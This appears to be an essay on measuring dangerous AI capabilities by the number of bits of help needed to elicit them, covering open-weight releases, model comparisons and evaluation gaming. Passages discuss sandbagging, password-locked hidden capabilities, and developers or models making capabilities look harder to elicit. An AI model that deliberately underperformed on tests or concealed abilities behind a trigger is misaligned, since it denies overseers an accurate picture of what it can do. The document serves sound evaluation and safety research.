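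Developers can allow for knowledge by measuring how often people actually find something that works. Let q be the probability that one attempt by a certain kind of person reaches the target. Someone who makes n independent attempts, and can recognise success, will probably succeed if n is at least 1/q. In bits, the condition is

−log2 q ≤ log2 n.

The left side is the difficulty for that kind of person, and the right side is the difficulty their budget covers. Suppose 50 beginners each write one prompt, and two of the prompts reach the target. Then q is about 4% and the difficulty is 4.6 bits, so a beginner who can try 25 prompts should succeed once on average.

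If none of the 50 prompts works, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is 5.8%, which corresponds to a difficulty of at least 4.1 bits. Unlike the length of a program, this quantity has a calculable statistical lower bound, but the bound is low. A study of 50 people can't rule out success by someone able to try hundreds of prompts, and its result applies only to people like the participants.

The two limits work best together. The length limit identifies additions that would spread easily once someone found them, while the pilot study estimates how soon a particular kind of person would find one unaided.

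### The knitting model as a test case

The data on the knitting model are enough to try this out. Suppose a publisher of knitting patterns wants to know who could use the model to abbreviate at least 70% of rows correctly. The computation limit is 1,000 tokens per row. The search effort is the reported 16 hours of work, 32 prompts and four training runs. The model, the software libraries and the 4,000-bit script don't count toward the description length.

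| Person or business | What they can add | Limit b | Best score found within b | Crosses 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | A short request and one public page | 500 bits | 58%, with the prompt | No |
| Yarn shop | The same, and a day of programming | 2,500 bits | 76%, with the prompt and checker | Yes |
| Rival publisher | The same, and 60 worked examples | 7,500 bits | 84%, with everything | Yes |

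Suppose somebody posts the 60 examples online. A pointer to them takes 30 bits, so the hobbyist can specify the prompt, the examples and the choice of seed in 240 + 30 + 2 = 272 bits. With these additions the model scores 70%, which is the target, so it has crossed the hobbyist threshold with no change in its weights.

The yarn shop's result depends on a different choice, which is whether the publisher counts the 4,000-bit script. Counting it raises the total for the prompt and checker from 1,840 bits to 5,840, so the model no longer crosses the threshold at 2,500 bits. But this makes no difference to a shop that got its script from the internet. The script should therefore count only if people in the shop's position would have to write it.

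### Publishing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune them, and the developer can't recall them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest judging such releases by I(T_δ; θ), the information the model contains about an unsafe task. They write that if the model contains little such information, releasing the weights doesn't make the task easier.

In one situation, a developer can establish that the value is low. Conditional complexity can't be negative, so

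I(T_δ; θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ the length of any known program that solves the task without the model.

If a 1,000-bit calendar program is public, no model contains more than 1,000 bits about naming weekdays. This upper bound holds however badly anyone has elicited the model.

When no short program is known, the bound is too high for the developer to show whether the value is low or high.

The definition can also classify a dangerous release as harmless, because it gives a model almost no credit for quickly finding answers that a short program could reach by brute force. For release decisions, the programs need a time limit based on how much computing time real people have available.

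A better comparison would also include what people already have. Let W stand for everything public, including other models with open weights. The information that a new release adds is

I(T_δ; θ | W) = C(T_δ | W) − C(T_δ | W, θ),

and it can't exceed C(T_δ | W). If an existing open model reaches the target with a known addition of 2,000 bits, a new release saves at most 2,000 bits. That may sound small, but those bits might contain the specialist method that most people lack. The bound is reassuring only if the 2,000-bit addition is itself easy to obtain.

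OpenAI took a different approach before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating worst-case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning, with web browsing for the biology tasks and a coding environment for the security challenges. The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold. In biology, gpt-oss might have been slightly more capable than existing open models, but it didn't substantially advance what was available.

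That study tests how high the score can go with no limit on the length of the addition. In principle, if no addition reaches the target without a limit, none will reach it under one, because a limit only removes options. In practice, the conclusion covers only the additions a team has tried, and fine-tuning can fail where a shorter prompt works.

A developer can combine the two approaches by doing the worst-case fine-tuning first. If the model reaches the target, the developer can then look for shorter additions, which would show whether repeating the result takes a large laboratory or only a single hobbyist. If the model misses the target by a wide margin after a serious attempt, finding the exact number of bits is less urgent.

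Evaluators also need to search harder when a model's weights will be published than when the model will only be hosted. If someone finds a short addition that works on a hosted model, the company can block it or withdraw the model. The company can't do either once the weights are published, so the evaluators' few weeks of work have to cover what outsiders may try over several years.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

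Developers often need to know how much a model has improved. Anthropic, for instance, promises a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed. Subtracting one description length from another may seem to measure the improvement.

Suppose the shortest known addition that reaches the target is 10,000 bits for the old model and 2,000 bits for the new one. The apparent improvement is 8,000 bits. But both figures are upper bounds, so the true values could lie anywhere between zero and those figures:

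0 ≤ C_old ≤ 10,000 and 0 ≤ C_new ≤ 2,000.

The difference C_old − C_new could therefore be anything from −2,000 to 10,000 bits, so the 8,000 bits are neither a minimum nor a maximum. For example, if an undiscovered 500-bit prompt works on the old model and the 2,000-bit program is the shortest for the new one, the old model needs less help.

Unequal effort makes the error worse, because evaluators usually work hardest on the newest model, with techniques that didn't exist when they tested the previous one. Part of the 8,000 bits may therefore come from better elicitation.

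Evaluators can check an apparent improvement with little effort by running every known program on both models. If the 2,000-bit program also works on the old model, the apparent improvement disappears. If it doesn't, evaluators can search the old model again with the new methods and the same budget. The remaining difference reflects what one search procedure found on the two models, but it still doesn't bound C_old − C_new.

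Comparing the two models' scores with a fixed program avoids the subtraction problem. If a 2,000-bit prompt gives 40% on the old model and 75% on the new one, both scores and the 35-point difference have ordinary error bars. The difference was measured for that prompt only, and another prompt might give a different result.

### When a failed search is informative

The most serious objection to a threshold in bits is that measurements can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because each measured length is only an upper bound on the shortest possible length. A developer with a commercial interest in not crossing the threshold could stop searching early and report that it found nothing.

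Ordinary capability tests have the same weakness, since a model that fails a benchmark might have passed with a better prompt. The draft threshold at least requires evaluators to state how hard they searched, so readers can compare that effort with what other people could do.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this comparison in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025). The paper covers both harm by people who misuse a model and harm by AI systems themselves, because the argument for trusting elicitation can differ between them. For misuse, the argument depends on whether the evaluators put at least as much skill and labour into the search as the people of concern would.

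A simple model shows how much labour matters. Suppose five specialists search for four weeks, or 800 hours in total, and find no addition within the limit. If one of their hours is worth 20 of an amateur's, the search equals 16,000 amateur hours. Assuming each amateur hour has the same independent chance of success, that chance is at most about 3/16,000, with 95% confidence.

One amateur who spends 500 hours then has at most a 9% chance of success. But 10,000 amateurs who spend ten hours each would put in 100,000 hours and could find as many as 19 working additions on average without contradicting the specialists' result, and only one of them would need to publish. So although the search is decent evidence about what an isolated person could do, it is weak evidence about a crowd.

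The conversion rate of 20 is a guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. At a rate of five, the isolated amateur's chance could be as high as 31%. A developer could estimate the rate by giving specialists and amateurs the same harmless elicitation problems and recording how long each group takes.

A developer's evaluators and outsiders differ in more than the hours they can spend. The evaluators may have versions of the model that don't refuse, unlimited fine-tuning and knowledge of how the company trained it. Outsiders may have more time, better knowledge of their own field and methods invented after the evaluation. They can also have other AI models write and test prompts, so measuring labour only in hours is out of date.

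Anthropic has set a similar goal for its safeguards, which is for its internal testers to find more potential jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. A contest like this on harmless tasks could show whether a company's evaluators find shorter additions than outsiders do.

Another way to calibrate a search is to hide capabilities in test models and see how many the evaluators recover. If they recover 20 of 20, we can be 95% confident that the search finds at least 86% of such capabilities. The figure applies to real models only if their latent capabilities are about as easy to bring out as the planted ones.

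Comparing evaluators with human adversaries is less useful when the harm would come from the AI system itself, because a model that deliberately does badly on tests may need no outside help to use its full ability later. OpenAI's framework lists this behaviour, known as sandbagging, as a subject for research. It proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a conservative upper limit on the model's true performance. If the threshold were set in bits, the second option would mean treating the model as having crossed it.

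Developers can also act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 when it determined that Astra "may" have Critical cyber capabilities. Similarly, a developer could start preparing safeguards when the shortest known addition is within, say, ten times the limit.

### Length, harm and public knowledge

A number of bits doesn't measure harm by itself. Forty bits might get a model to write a sonnet or to do something dangerous. In the draft threshold, b represents only how much help the model needs to reach the target score, so the task and target score have to represent the harm. If the task is badly chosen, the threshold is useless even if the bits are counted carefully.

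Even with a well-chosen task, a model that crosses the threshold may help people less than expected, because they can misjudge its answers or fail at the practical work, as some trials found. If a model crosses at a small b, developers can treat that as a reason to run such a trial, or to apply safeguards until they have run one. They can count bits first, since that takes only days or weeks.

Evaluators need two cutoff dates for public knowledge, one for the baseline and one for the crossing test. To measure what a model adds, they need a baseline without it. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. For its higher threshold on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But someone eliciting the model today can use prompts, manuals and datasets published this week. The crossing test should therefore use a current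 list of the public material it leaves out of the description length, even when the baseline is years old.

A verdict therefore holds only for a limited time. As the knitting example showed, once someone uploads the relevant information, a person who had to add thousands of bits can add just a pointer instead. A developer could repeat the measurements on a schedule, and sooner if someone publishes a relevant dataset or elicitation method.

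The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem when b is small. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' scripts range from 2,080 to 8,376 bits, depending on the method. If the limit were 2,500 bits including the script, the longest script would exceed it before the elicitor had added anything. The same difference in length would hardly matter among programs of several million bits.

A developer can deal with this by publishing a standard script for each method and leaving its length out of the count. Even then, a limit below a few thousand bits is meaningful only on the stated machine, and a regulator couldn't compare two companies' figures unless both used the same machine.

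### Pressure on the number

Once safeguards depend on description length, a developer has a reason to make a capability look harder to elicit without making the model safer. It could choose an unusually hard version of the task, count boilerplate that everyone already has, or assign the search to inexperienced staff. It could also train the model to perform the task only after receiving a random 2,000-bit password.

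The password would be an obstacle for customers who can only send prompts, but it might barely hinder anyone who can fine-tune the weights, since fine-tuning on a single demonstration restored much of the hidden performance in some password-locked models. Evaluators should therefore test every kind of addition that the person of concern could use, including training data.

Other forms of gaming are easier to expose because a judge can check a program by counting its bits and running it on unused questions. A developer could pay outsiders for any successful program shorter than the shortest one it knows of. For a dangerous task, a trusted third party would have to keep the program and its results, but companies could test their search methods by running the same contest publicly on harmless tasks.

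External reviewers could provide another check by inspecting the search log and asking why the team abandoned a promising method. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead. It requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers models past the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

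Publishing the exact description length carries some risk. If a company announced that a 20-bit addition unlocks a dangerous capability, everyone would learn that about a million attempts might be enough to find it. The company could instead announce that the model had crossed the threshold and share the exact length only with reviewers.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model often don't reveal the probabilities it gives to tokens. Outside evaluators then can't encode a prompt with the model itself, or calculate prompt value or excess description length.

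The draft threshold needs none of these. The score depends only on the model's answers, and any public language model can encode the prompt. The resulting length is valid for a reference machine with the public model built in. If the hidden model would have used 2.5 bits per token and the public one uses 3, a 200-token prompt counts as 600 bits instead of 500. With a limit of 550 bits, this difference would change the verdict, so the threshold has to specify the encoder in advance.

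A fixed public encoder also makes models easier to compare, because the same prompt has the same length for all of them. The drawback is that a model's familiarity with a subject no longer reduces that length.

When access is closed, evaluators also have to decide what to test. Anthropic's recommendations cover harm through a company's products and harm after someone steals the weights. A customer faces filters and may be unable to fine-tune the model, while a thief can remove the filters and train it on anything. The same weights could therefore stay below a 500-bit threshold in the product and cross it once stolen, so a developer would need to measure both cases.
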